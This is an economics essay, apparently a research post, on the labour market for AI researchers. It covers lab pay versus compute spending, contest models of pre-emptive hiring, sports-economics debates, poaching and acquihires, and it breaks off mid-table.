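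Paying in shares also changes the contest. In the model, labs that lose don't get their spending back. But if a lab pays a researcher in shares that will be worth $20 million if it wins and nothing if it loses, the award costs it $10 million on average at even odds. The lab bears that cost only if it wins, when it can afford to. Labs with little cash can therefore use shares to outbid richer companies, provided that researchers believe those labs could win. About $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.7 billion pay bill for the third quarter of 2026 was stock, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026).

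Shares that employees have not yet earned help a lab keep them, because a rival that hires them must make up for the shares they lose by leaving. At the listing price, Anthropic's restricted stock units were worth about $85 billion. Its older options, worth $119 billion, do less to keep employees, who can already exercise about $73 billion of them. Selected shareholders, including current and former employees, had already sold $4.66 billion of shares at about $26 each in April 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026).

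Researchers also stay at labs for reasons other than money. Mint cites a finding by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, that Anthropic retains staff better than rival labs do. A ByteDance researcher told the Chinese reporters that he turns down a competitor because it organises its teams badly. Many young researchers there prefer a central role in training a leading model to more cash now, because the role will improve their later offers. If a researcher would accept less to work at a lab she likes, her reservation wage is lower and more of her actual pay is rent.

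### Pay compared with compute

Anthropic spent about $3.1 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026 and $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 35 cents on people for each dollar of compute. In the third quarter, personnel cost $1.7 billion and compute nearly $10 billion, so the figure fell to about 17 cents.

These figures understate pay because they leave out the restricted stock units. If Anthropic had gone public on 30 June, it would have recorded another $2.9 billion for them at once. Even with all of that added, pay for the first half would be $6 billion, two thirds of the compute bill. The units should add roughly $11 billion a year from now on, but compute spending is growing too. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity.

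The pattern was similar in 2025, when compute took more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses. In the research that Goolsbee studied, by contrast, most of the money went to pay. Romer's answer that equipment was too small a part of research to matter does not apply to an AI lab.

The difference limits how much of an extra dollar researchers can capture. Suppose a lab spends 26 per cent of its money on staff, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, and the supply of staff is completely fixed. If compute has a supply elasticity of 3, compute suppliers and staff in the competitive model together keep about 44 cents of each dollar as rent. If the lab bought only compute, suppliers would keep 25 cents. Fixed talent raises the total a good deal, but the lab would still spend most of its money on compute.

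A shortage of researchers can tightly limit progress even when their pay is a small share of spending. A recruiter told the Chinese reporters that compute and data are wasted without the right people. If a lab can run only as many good experiments as its senior researchers can design, more chips will add less and less. Budget shares show who gets the money, but to say how much research that money buys, we would need to know how well chips can substitute for researchers.

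### Supply over one, five and ten years

The number of people who can lead the largest training runs hardly changes within a year. A recruiter quoted in 华尔街见闻 says that only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. A ByteDance recruiter said that when the company began looking for core researchers in 2024, its list had a few hundred names. Neither figure is a full count, but both come from people whose job is to find these researchers.

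Even so, a single lab can expand quickly. Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. If growth was steady, it had about 2,000 employees in the third quarter of 2025, so its headcount rose about 2.7-fold over the next year while its personnel cost per employee rose by 30 per cent. That implies a supply elasticity of 3.7. But one lab can hire from all the others, and many of Anthropic's new employees were not researchers. The personnel cost figure also leaves out the restricted stock units, so pay rose by more than 30 per cent. The elasticity for the whole industry must therefore be much lower.

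Migration has the same ambiguity, because a researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco adds to American supply without adding to the world's. Anthropic had 59 H-1B applications certified in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, up from 10 a year earlier, and OpenAI had 63, up from 20, according to Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H 1B*. Google's fell by 64 per cent and Amazon's by 30 per cent. A recruiter called a new $100,000 visa fee "a rounding error" next to the cost of missing the right researcher. A federal judge later blocked the fee, but the Trump administration has proposed another of about the same size, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman 2026). Fees of this size matter little to a leading lab hiring a star researcher, but delays or limits on the number of visas could matter much more.

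Training new researchers starts to increase the supply over about five years. The Chinese specialists who earn 10 million yuan often have only three to five years' experience, so today's graduates could join them by 2031. The number of places to learn limits how many can do so, and ChinaTechNews reports that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training. Freeman and Van Reenen describe research as producing skills as well as knowledge, with the skills worth most in young people, who have longer careers ahead of them. By that reasoning, people who work on a large training run also learn how to lead the next one, and a bigger supply of chips should eventually increase the supply of researchers.

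How much higher pay increases the supply of research talent depends on who receives it. Doctoral interns at China's largest technology companies can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, or more than 100,000 a month, compared with an average of 10,000 a month two years ago. Such pay for beginners gives students a reason to enter the field and people in physics or mathematics a reason to switch. Paying an established star another $10 million gives her little reason to do more research, though it may encourage students who hope to become stars.

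American history suggests that foreign students respond faster than domestic ones. Romer reports that between 1986 and 1995, the number of US citizens who received doctorates in natural science and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number of non-citizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. The total grew by about half, but this was not purely a response to pay, because universities had also opened more places. The number of American bachelor's degrees in computer science was about the same at the end of the period as in the early 1980s, despite the personal computer and the internet.

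A new discipline can be built in ten years or more. Romer credits government support with creating computer science as an academic field in the 1960s. The share of the American labour force working as scientists and engineers in R&D rose from 0.3 per cent in 1950 to about 0.8 per cent in the late 1960s, then stopped growing. So the supply of researchers can expand greatly, but higher wages alone may not be enough to expand it.

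It is less clear whether the effect would extend to the very best researchers. If leading AI research requires exceptional natural ability, which Marshall's fishermen did not need, doubling the number of graduates will double the number of stars only if the new entrants are as gifted as the old ones. High pay has probably already attracted many of the most gifted people, so the supply of top researchers will probably grow more slowly than the field as a whole.

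### AI as a substitute for researchers

Labs may not have to wait for universities to train more researchers if AI can do the work. Anthropic's own model, Claude, made more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Claude also runs experiments, processes training data and carries out safety audits. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing its work.

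Since April 2026, the monthly value of this internal use, at the prices Anthropic charges customers, has exceeded the company's staff pay, excluding stock. That pay averaged about $150 million a month in the first half of the year. But Anthropic spends only about 15 cents to serve each dollar of customer revenue, so if internal use costs the same to serve, $150 million of it takes about $22 million of compute. The value of internal use rose more than 250-fold between January and September, so the cost has since become much larger.

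That is a very large increase in the supply of labour much like that of junior engineers, but it hasn't yet reduced the demand for people. Anthropic's pay bill in the third quarter was 3.5 times what it had been a year earlier, partly because the company grew. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so each extra employee may be worth more to the company even without a race.

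Alternatively, AI may replace some kinds of research work and make others more valuable. If agents can do a $500,000 engineer's job for $100,000, employers will stop paying $500,000 for that job alone. But a researcher who directs a hundred agents controls more work and more compute than one who directs five people. By the earlier arithmetic, a 1 per cent improvement in her judgement is worth more, so her pay should rise. ChinaTechNews describes a similar market, though it doesn't attribute the change to AI. Companies that once made offers to middling candidates now want almost exclusively people who have completed whole projects at leading labs.

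So talent stops being a limit only if AI can also choose which experiments to run. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI can't yet improve itself without people, though Anthropic warned earlier in 2026 that this could happen before people are ready. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus as making such self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and arguing that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

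If Anthropic or a rival succeeds in automating AI research, much of the rent that star researchers now earn would go to Nvidia and the memory makers. Automated researchers run on chips, so the labs would bid for computing power with money they now spend on people. A given increase in spending would also buy more research than it does today, because the supply of chips responds to price much faster than the supply of experienced researchers.

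## Hiring to deny talent to a rival: the theory

For now, a lab that wants another experienced research leader usually has to hire one away from a competitor, which leaves the competitor with one fewer. In the two-lab model, each lab took its rival's holdings as given, so it valued only its own gain. A lab that also counts its rival's loss will pay up to twice as much for the same researcher.

### What one more researcher is worth

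Suppose two labs spend a year competing for a prize V of $10 billion. Only 1,000 people can do the research (T = 1,000), each lab employs 500 of them (x₁ = x₂ = 500), and a lab's chance of winning is its share of these researchers. If lab 1 hires one more person from outside this group, its chance rises by x₂/T², or 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $5 million.

If the recruit comes from lab 2 instead, lab 2's loss improves lab 1's chance by a further x₁/T². The hire is then worth

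V·x₂/T² + V·x₁/T² = V/T

because x₁ and x₂ add up to T. That is $10 million, twice as much as before. When everyone works for one lab or the other, lab 1's chance is simply x₁/T, and each hire adds 1/T to it however many people the lab already has.

Lab 2 can make the same calculation, so the labs bid each researcher's pay up to $10 million. The 1,000 researchers together receive $10 billion, which is the whole prize. In the ordinary contest they would have received half of it.

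The larger a lab's share of the researchers, the more of this value comes from denial. A lab that employs a share s of them gains (1 − s)·V/T from having one more and s·V/T from its rival having one fewer. If it employs 80 per cent of them, the next hire is worth $2 million for her work and $8 million for her absence from the rival.

Hiring a rival's researcher can therefore be worth paying for even if the researcher then does nothing. If the two labs are equal, lab 1 would pay up to $5 million to keep one of lab 2's researchers idle. Companies have made similar arrangements with lawyers. A 1997 tax ruling let Dana Corp., an American company, deduct the annual retainer it paid to Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen and Katz, a law firm specialising in takeovers. The firm did little or no work for Dana in most years, and one stated reason for the retainer was to keep its services from rivals.

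### Two firms and four engineers

The Dana case comes from *Rent-Seeking with Scarce Talent* (Dakhlia and Pecorino, 2004), the main theoretical study of pre-emptive hiring, which is hiring someone partly to keep them from working for a rival. In the paper's example, two engineering firms, Artemis and Babel, compete to design a tunnel between Morocco and Spain. Only the four former chief engineers of the Channel Tunnel have the right experience, and each has a reservation wage of $100,000. Winning is worth $1 million to Artemis and $500,000 to Babel, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the engineers hired.

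If engineers were plentiful at $100,000, Artemis would hire two and Babel one. A third engineer would raise Artemis's chance of winning from two thirds to three quarters, which is worth about $83,000, less than the engineer's pay.

With only four engineers, this outcome is not stable. If Artemis offers each of them slightly more than $100,000, Babel can't enter the contest, and Artemis earns about $600,000 instead of $467,000. But Babel will respond by offering to pay up to $125,000 per engineer, because when all four have jobs, each is worth a quarter of the prize to a firm. Artemis therefore has to offer just over $125,000.

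| | Plentiful engineers | Only four engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Hired by Artemis | 2 | 4 |
| Hired by Babel | 1 | 0 |
| Pay per engineer | $100,000 | just over $125,000 |
| Artemis's expected profit | $467,000 | $500,000 |
| Babel's expected profit | $67,000 | nothing |
| Total paid to engineers | $300,000 | $500,000 |

The ordinary equilibrium used only three of the four engineers, so engineers did not seem scarce. Adding a fifth would not restore that equilibrium, because Artemis could hire all five at $100,000 each and earn $500,000, more than the $467,000 it earned in the ordinary equilibrium. With six engineers, hiring them all would leave Artemis only $400,000, so it would go back to hiring two.

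### The general result

Call the two prizes R₁ and R₂, with R₁ the larger, and the reservation wage w. If talent is plentiful, the two sides hire

T₁* = R₁²·R₂ / (w·(R₁ + R₂)²) and T₂* = R₁·R₂² / (w·(R₁ + R₂)²)

Dakhlia and Pecorino prove that this ordinary equilibrium exists only if the total supply of talent, T, is at least 2T₁* + T₂*. With less talent than that, the side with the larger prize does better by hiring everyone. T₁* is never smaller than T₂*, so talent counts as scarce until there is at least 50 per cent more of it than the two sides would ordinarily use.

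When talent is scarce, the side with the larger prize hires all of it and is certain to win. It pays just over R₂/T per person, or just over w if that is higher. In the usual case, where R₂/T is higher, it pays about R₂ in total and keeps about R₁ − R₂. That is the most it could keep, because engineers in the model accept any winning offer without bargaining for more.

Even a tiny difference between the prizes produces this outcome. When all the talent is employed, each unit is worth R₁/T to one side and R₂/T to the other, regardless of how much either already has. The side with the larger prize therefore outbids the other for every person. If the prizes are exactly equal, the wage is R/T, any division of the talent is an equilibrium, and neither side makes a profit.

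The paper's appendix shows that the result doesn't depend on the simple formula for winning. Suppose lab A has 60 researchers, lab B has 30, and a team of ten becomes available. A's chance of winning is 70 per cent if it hires the team and 60 per cent if B does. Each lab's chance is therefore ten percentage points higher if it hires the team than if its rival does. This difference is the same for both labs in any two-sided contest, even if one uses talent much better, so the lab with the larger prize always bids more.

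The winner may regret the whole business. It would have been better off in the ordinary equilibrium if

R₁ − R₂ < R₁³/(R₁ + R₂)²

which simplifies to R₂ > 0.618·R₁. Suppose Babel's prize is $900,000 instead of $500,000, and there are six engineers. Treating talent as divisible, as the general model does, the firms would ordinarily hire the equivalent of 4.7 engineers, and Artemis would earn $277,000 and Babel $202,000. Because talent is scarce, Artemis hires all six at $150,000 each and keeps only $100,000, while Babel gets nothing. The engineers receive $900,000 instead of $474,000.

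The comparison assumes there are enough engineers for the ordinary outcome to be possible. When engineers are scarcer, the firms have even more to gain from restraint. In the earlier example of two equal AI labs, suppose each researcher's reservation wage is $600,000. If each lab hired 500 people at that wage, it would expect to make $4.7 billion, but bidding leaves it with nothing. Dakhlia and Pecorino suggest this is why sports leagues adopt salary caps and limit team sizes. Employers without a league to set such rules have sometimes made no-poach agreements instead.

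### The dispute in sports economics

Sports economists have argued for two decades about whether a team should count its rival's loss of talent as part of the gain from hiring. Their standard model has two teams and a fixed supply of players. It assumes that whenever one team signs a unit of talent, the other loses one, which is called the fixed-supply conjecture. In the simple contest with equal prizes, this assumption gives a wage of V/T, where V is the prize and T is the total supply of talent.

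Szymanski (2004), in *Professional Team Sports Are Only a Game*, objected that this conjecture is inconsistent with a Nash equilibrium, in which each side makes its best choice while taking the other side's choice as given. A team that takes its rival's talent as given can't also assume that the rival's talent will shrink. Removing the conjecture lowers the wage to V/(2T). Eckard (2006), in *Comment*, replied that a fixed supply is a reasonable assumption for a sports league within a season because its labour market is so unusual.

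Both sides had a point, but Madden (2010), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Basic Team Sports Leagues*, noted that both assume teams can't influence the wage, which is odd when there are only two buyers. He proposed that teams choose how much to spend, and that the wage then adjusts until total spending buys all the talent. Owners do typically set a budget and leave the signings to coaches. With a fixed supply, the wage is again V/(2T), but for a better reason. A team that raises its budget knows it will take players from its rival but also drive up the price of every player it already has.

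The result changes if teams choose quantities of talent and know that they affect the wage. Driskill and Vrooman (2014), in *It's Not Over 'til the Fat Lady Sings*, point out that almost any division of talent is then an equilibrium if the supply is fixed. If one team takes 60 per cent, the other can do no better than take the remaining 40. To choose among these equilibria, they start with a supply that responds slightly to pay and make it less and less responsive, and the wage falls towards the reservation wage. In their example, teams that take the wage as given would pay 37 per cent more than the reservation wage.

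Madden (2015), in *“Walrasian Fixed Supply Conjecture” Versus “Contest-Nash” Solutions to Sports League Models*, still argued that spending should be the choice variable and suggested that the debate might be over. Winfree, in *This Game is Being Played Under Protest*, disagreed, arguing that Madden's model is one of many and that its assumptions don't hold in every league.

*Bidding for talent in sport* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2018) models clubs that make wage offers to individual players, each of whom accepts the best offer. A player is contested if both clubs make her an acceptable offer, and a club that fails to sign her will face her on the pitch. If only one club wants her, she is uncontested, and hiring her takes nothing from the rival. A club therefore counts its rival's loss only when bidding for contested players.

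When players are scarce enough, there is an equilibrium in which both clubs bid for everyone, and the wage includes the full value of denial. This is the result that the fixed-supply conjecture was meant to give, but here each club takes its rival's offers as given, exactly as Szymanski wanted. (Dakhlia and Pecorino had made a similar point about their own auction.)

Here is what each approach implies for two equal labs with a prize of $10 billion, 1,000 researchers and a reservation wage of $600,000.

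| What each lab takes as given | Pay | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The total amount of talent | V/T | $10 million |
| The rival's talent and the wage | V/(2T) | $5 million |
| The rival's budget | V/(2T) | $5 million |
| The rival's talent, but not the wage | reservation wage | $600,000 |
| The rival's offers to each person | V/T | $10 million |

The highest figure is almost 17 times the lowest, although the prize, the labs and the researchers are the same in every row. Individual offers seem the most realistic assumption for well-known AI researchers. Labs approach them by name, and their current employers often respond, as the Chinese start-ups did when a larger company offered their engineers triple pay. Budgets may better describe how a lab hires hundreds of less prominent staff.

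Bidding for individuals can also lead clubs to chase the same players and leave equally good ones without an offer, since the clubs decide whom to approach. The AI equivalent would be a bidding war over famous researchers while others of similar ability receive no offers.

A star can also earn more than the revenue she brings in. In Burguet and Sákovics' extension with one star, the club that loses her will probably hire more ordinary players to compensate. Suppose a club's revenue is $50 million higher if it has the star than if its rival does, and it can spend $10 million less than the rival on the rest of the team. It will bid up to $60 million for her.

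### Raising a rival's costs

Antitrust economists study a related strategy, in which a company gains by making its competitors' inputs more expensive or harder to get. Alcoa, the American aluminium producer, allegedly paid electric utilities to sign contracts that stopped them from supplying rival producers, even though it bought no electricity from those utilities itself.

A company can gain from raising its rivals' costs even if its own costs rise too. In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) show that a group of firms gains if the market price rises by more than the group's average cost. They study regulation that firms lobby for, but note that the same condition applies when firms raise costs by private means.

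In a contest, the effect works through the chance of winning. Suppose two labs are equal except that staff make up 15 per cent of lab A's costs and 40 per cent of lab B's, because A relies more on computing power. If a bidding war raises everyone's pay by 20 per cent, A's costs rise by 3 per cent and B's by 8 per cent. In the simple contest, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 51.2 per cent, and its expected gain after input costs rises from 25 to 26.2 per cent of the prize. With a prize of $10 billion, the pay rise is worth about $120 million to A, even though its own employees cost more.

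A lab can gain by raising the general level of pay, even if it hires no one, provided its rival depends more on staff. This differs from hiring a particular person to deny her to a rival. The lab has to raise pay across the market, which a single large offer may not do.

Salop and colleagues also consider a case in which the firms that want a cost-raising rule must outbid the firms it would harm. In pre-emptive hiring, Artemis must likewise outbid Babel, which will pay up to the amount it would lose without the talent. Excluding Babel is therefore expensive if Babel has a lot to lose.

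*Equilibrium strategic overbuying* (Avenel and Christin, 2011) models two firms that buy from a supplier with limited capacity. To exclude its competitor, a firm may buy more than it would if the supplier had no such limit, and may even throw some of the input away. The effect on overall welfare is ambiguous.

Trying to deny an input to rivals can increase the total amount in use. In *Competitive Foreclosure* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2017), companies that sell competing products each try to keep inputs from the others. This drives up input prices, but the companies also buy more in total, which partly offsets the usual tendency of sellers with market power to produce too little. In AI, the equivalent would be labs hiring people from finance or physics whom they wouldn't have wanted if they had no rivals.

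American law makes overbidding hard to prove. According to *Predation by the Dominant Buyer* (Alderman and Blair, 2022), a plaintiff must show that the defendant paid so much for the input that it sold its finished product below average cost, and that it had a reasonable chance of recovering its losses once the rival was gone. This test suits a sawmill that overpays for logs better than it suits a lab, because a lab that spends heavily on research years before the revenue arrives might sell below average cost without having overpaid for anyone.

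### Why no lab has hired everyone

AI research easily meets Dakhlia and Pecorino's condition for scarcity. With two nearly equal prizes, talent is scarce if hiring everyone at the reservation wage would cost less than three quarters of the prize. For a prize of $10 billion and a reservation wage of $600,000, talent is scarce if there are fewer than 12,500 qualified researchers. Recruiters' estimates for China were a few hundred at most.

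A lab also loses nothing by winning easily, so it lacks one deterrent to hoarding talent that sports clubs face. A football club that signs every good player will have nobody worth playing against, and fans will stop buying tickets.

The model therefore predicts that one lab will employ everyone who can lead a large training run. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and around a dozen Chinese companies have such people.

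Researchers' preferences probably explain much of this. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, and the prize is worth $10 billion to lab 1 and $9 billion to lab 2. Lab 1 will pay up to $10 million for each researcher and lab 2 up to $9 million. Anyone at lab 2 who would give up more than $1 million a year to work there rather than at lab 1 will stay. When the prizes are close in value, lab 1 can outbid lab 2 by only a little, so modest preferences are enough to keep both labs staffed. The theory's most surprising prediction, that a tiny advantage wins everything, is therefore its least robust.

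Dakhlia and Pecorino acknowledge that talent may not go to the highest bidder, but expect this to matter less in law, lobbying and patent races than in sport. AI researchers seem closer to athletes, since some turn down more money for a better role or team. Burguet and Sákovics show that if players value working for one club at an extra $1 million, the other club has to pay $1 million more for the same talent.

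Crowding within a team works in the same direction. A team with the best third baseman has little for the second-best to do, so the second-best will probably sign elsewhere. Similarly, a lab has only a few large training runs to lead. It might still want to hire a surplus leader to keep her from a rival, since denial alone was worth half of the full value when the labs were equal. But she has good reason to refuse, because a researcher with nothing to do soon falls behind in a fast-moving field. A law firm on retainer doesn't have this problem, since it can keep working for everyone except its client's rivals.

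Diminishing returns can also keep talent spread out, but only if they apply to something other than the race. Within the contest, both labs still value each hire by the same swing in the odds, so the lab with the larger prize outbids the other no matter how quickly returns diminish. It is different when researchers also improve products for paying customers. Suppose the first researcher at either lab is worth $5 million a year to customers, and each further one is worth $5,000 less than the one before. Adding this to the race value, the labs with prizes of $10 billion and $9 billion value another researcher equally when lab 1 has 600 people and lab 2 has 400:

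- Lab 1: $10 million from the race + $2 million from customers = $12 million
- Lab 2: $9 million from the race + $3 million from customers = $12 million

Lab 2 needs its next researcher more, because it has fewer people serving customers, and this exactly offsets its smaller prize. Burguet and Sákovics make a similar assumption so that both clubs hire players in their model. In their example, a club with a tenth of its rival's power to draw fans employs 31 per cent of the talent.

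Hiring researchers away from their current employers is also expensive. The theory assumes that all researchers are auctioned at once, but in practice they already have jobs. A rival that wanted to hire Anthropic's whole staff would have to compensate them for most of their unvested shares before offering anyone a raise.

These obstacles spread researchers among several labs, but they don't remove the incentive to deny talent. Each lab may still pay more for a person because a rival wants her. In the customer example, pay is higher than the $9 million that would have been enough to hire everyone if their work were useful only in the race.

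The doubling is an upper limit, partly because the effect shrinks as the number of labs grows. With n equal labs, researchers in the ordinary contest already earn V·(n − 1)/(n·T), so counting rivals' losses multiplies their pay by n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two labs, 1.25 for five and 1.11 for ten. This fits Madden's remark that the fixed-supply result may be justified in leagues with many clubs, since the two ways of counting then give nearly the same wage. Burguet and Sákovics add that with more than two clubs the market may split into segments with different wages, where each club competes against only some of the others.

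Replacement lowers the premium further. Suppose that when a lab loses a researcher, a fraction d of her contribution is really lost, and the lab makes up the rest by promoting someone or because she has already taught her colleagues what she knows. Hiring her is then worth

(V/T)·(1 − s + d·s)

to a lab with a share s of the talent. If s is 20 per cent and d is one half, the value is 90 per cent of V/T, compared with 80 per cent for a lab that ignores its rivals. Denial then adds only an eighth to what the lab will pay. For a lab with half of the talent and a rival that can't replace her at all, it still adds 100 per cent.

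Chips also reduce the researchers' share of the prize. Researchers could capture all of it only because talent was the model's only input. If a 1 per cent increase in talent adds only a quarter of a per cent to a lab's research, the ordinary wage with two equal labs is V/(8T) and the wage with denial is V/(4T), or $1.25 million and $2.5 million in the opening example. Denial still doubles pay, but the researchers' total pay under denial falls from the whole prize to a quarter of it.

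## Poaching, acquihires and reserved capacity in practice

Labs usually find experienced researchers at their competitors, so a lab that only wanted good staff would recruit from the same few places as one that wanted to weaken its rivals. To tell whether a lab is trying to deny its rivals people or chips, we have to look for behaviour that ordinary hiring or buying doesn't explain, such as paying for them and leaving them unused.

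### Staff who change places

Meta hired 778 research scientists in the twelve months to August 2026 and lost 785, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026). The count comes from People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn data. Departures came to about 19 per cent of Meta's research staff, the highest rate among four leading labs.

The near-perfect balance is less reliable than it looks. People in AI identifies researchers by keyword from self-written profiles, so it can miscount anyone who changes title or is slow to update. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, another firm that works from public information, found that three people joined Meta in 2025 for each one who left. Zeki covers an earlier period and also counts several kinds of engineer, which may explain part of the gap. Both firms put the growth of Anthropic's research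 staff at around 150 per cent a year.

Suppose that two labs each employ 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year, and that each hires 190 of the other's. Both still have 1,000 researchers and the same chance of winning. But if each move uses up three months of work in handing over one job and learning another, each lab loses nearly 5 per cent of a year's research. If the movers also double their pay, and everyone else gets a 25 per cent raise to stay, each lab's pay bill rises 39 per cent, from $1 billion to $1.39 billion.

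Moves can also make research more productive, because people carry methods with them. 华尔街见闻 credits Zhou Chang, who left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, with a quick breakthrough in image and video work that led to ByteDance's successful Seedance model. If a researcher is much more useful in her new job, the three lost months are small compared with the gain.

ByteDance has in turn lost nearly 70 specialists from Seed, its model-building unit, including about 30 to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews. That count has passed through two other news outlets, and the dates are uncertain, since ChinaTechNews places the departures in the past year and 华尔街见闻 reports about the same number for 2025. At the end of 2025 ByteDance raised its bonus budget by 35 per cent and lifted the pay ceiling for every grade, partly because the old scale no longer covered its best-paid researchers.

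### A list of ten names

The clearest statement of a motive to deprive a rival of staff comes from an unnamed employee of a large Chinese technology company, who spoke to the same 华尔街见闻 reporters as the recruiters. He said his company had identified a competitor's ten most important people and set out to approach all of them. It would hire those willing to move, and encourage the others to start their own companies and help them find investors.

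The offer of help with a start-up is hard to explain as ordinary hiring, because the company gets no work from a researcher who leaves to found a business. It gains mainly because she no longer works for the competitor, though it may also hope to invest in her company or buy it later. This is one anonymous account, and the article doesn't say how many of the ten left.

ByteDance has prepared for such raids. One employee said that Seed keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research areas, more than the work requires, so that one can fill in if a competitor hires away the entire other team. Like the locks in Tullock's account of theft, the duplicate teams make poaching less rewarding, since a rival gains little from removing people whom ByteDance can replace at once. They also keep a second set of scarce researchers from other employers, even if ByteDance hired them only for protection.

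Meta's recruitment in 2025 looks more like an attempt to catch up by hiring the best people it could get than an attempt to cripple one competitor. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drew up a wish list and visited people at home. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that the recruits came from several companies, including Anthropic and Apple. If Meta had been trying to cripple one competitor, it would have concentrated its offers there.

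Meta came closest to stripping a rival of its staff at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Infobae's *El último movimiento de Meta en la carrera de la IA* (2026) reports that Meta had hired seven of the founding team by April 2026. Meta put at least some of them to work. NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* reports that Joshua Gross, who had built the start-up's main product, now leads engineering teams at Meta, and that the start-up hired its new technology chief from Meta.

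Hiring a researcher keeps her from rivals only while she stays. At least three researchers resigned from Meta's new superintelligence lab within about two months of its hiring spree, and two of them were back at OpenAI after less than a month, according to Gizmodo. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, turned down a Meta package that reportedly included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined a few months later. In September 2026 he was leaving Meta, having waited for it to launch its Muse models (Albergotti 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). Luke Metz went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI, and then to Meta in August (Fried 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

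A lab that hires a researcher may also be keeping her from rivals other than her old employer. Zeki found that, of the people who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. If a researcher has already decided to leave DeepMind, the lab that hires her does DeepMind no further harm but keeps her from the other two labs.

### Buying a team that a rival could use better

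An acquihire is the purchase of a company, or of a licence from it or a stake in it, mainly to obtain its staff. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) shows that a firm may buy a start-up mostly to keep its team from a competitor, even when the start-up doesn't compete in the buyer's market and the team would be more productive if left alone. The paper calls this talent hoarding.

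The model has two competing firms and a start-up in an unrelated market. Each firm is either a good or a poor match for the start-up's staff, and only that firm knows which. Firm 1 discovers the start-up and can make an offer. If it doesn't buy the start-up, firm 2 gets a chance to.

Suppose each firm earns $100 million and the start-up is worth $20 million on its own. The profits after a purchase, before subtracting the price, are as follows:

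| | Buyer earns | Competitor earns |
|---|---|---|
| No purchase | – | $100 million |
| Poor match buys | $112 million | $95 million |
| Good match buys | $130 million | $80 million |

A firm that is a good match for the team gains $30 million from a purchase that costs $20 million, so it always buys. A poor match gains only $12 million, so the purchase by itself loses $8 million. But if firm 1 declines and firm 2 is a good match, firm 1's profit falls by $20 million. Even as a poor match, firm 1 therefore buys if it thinks the chance that firm 2 is a good match is at least 8/20, or 40 per cent.

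In general, writing Π for a firm's ordinary profit, π for the value of the start-up, B for a poorly matched buyer's profit and D for a firm's profit when its competitor is a well-matched buyer, a poor match buys if the probability λ that its competitor is a good match satisfies

λ ≥ (π + Π − B)/(Π − D)

Hoarding is more likely if the start-up is cheap, if the competitor would probably be a good match, and if the firm would lose a lot to a stronger competitor.

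Customers lose the start-up's product but may gain from a more efficient buyer. Benkert and colleagues consider the case where good matches help customers on balance and poor ones hurt them. They find that acquihires then do harm only at intermediate values of λ. If good matches are rare, buyers that are poor matches don't hoard talent, so the only purchases are good ones. If good matches are very common, most purchases are good anyway. A regulator who can't tell good acquihires from poor ones might therefore do harm by banning them all.

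The result depends heavily on one firm getting to the team first. If both firms in the example bid at the same time, the start-up does best by selling to the good match, because the two firms' combined profits are then $210 million instead of $207 million. Every AI lab knows who the famous researchers are, so the model fits small, obscure teams better. Benkert and colleagues cite American data on purchases by five large technology companies between 2010 and 2019, in which about 65 per cent of deals cost less than $25 million and more than half involved fewer than ten employees.

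Employers can recreate the advantage of going first by giving recruits less time to collect competing bids. Some Chinese AI companies pay new recruits a signing bonus of three months' salary if they start within a week, two months' if they start within two weeks, and nothing after three weeks, according to 华尔街见闻.

Hoarding also becomes less likely if the start-up can bargain for part of the gain. If the founders get half, the threshold in the example rises from 40 to 53 per cent. Hoarding disappears as the number of competitors becomes large, although in one of the paper's examples it is more common with three firms than with two. A dominant firm has the strongest motive to hoard because it has the most to lose.

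A firm that buys technology its competitor could use better can license it to that competitor, and both firms gain, but it can't resell employees. Benkert and colleagues therefore conclude that firms in their model have reason to hoard people but not technology.

Talent hoarding should also lead companies to hire more people in good times and often to lay off more in bad ones. Commenting on the 2022 and 2023 layoffs, the technology writer John Gruber said big companies had been hiring everyone, needed or not, to keep talent from competitors. Low interest rates and the pandemic boom would also have produced over-hiring, so the layoffs are consistent with talent hoarding but don't prove it.

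### Licences that come with people

In most of the largest AI acquihires since 2024, the buyer has hired the founders and main staff directly and paid the start-up for a licence to its technology, instead of buying the company. 宁 gives most of the terms below. National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* gives the range for Groq, which designs chips for running AI models.

| Year | Buyer and start-up | Reported payment | Who moved |
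|---|---|---|---|
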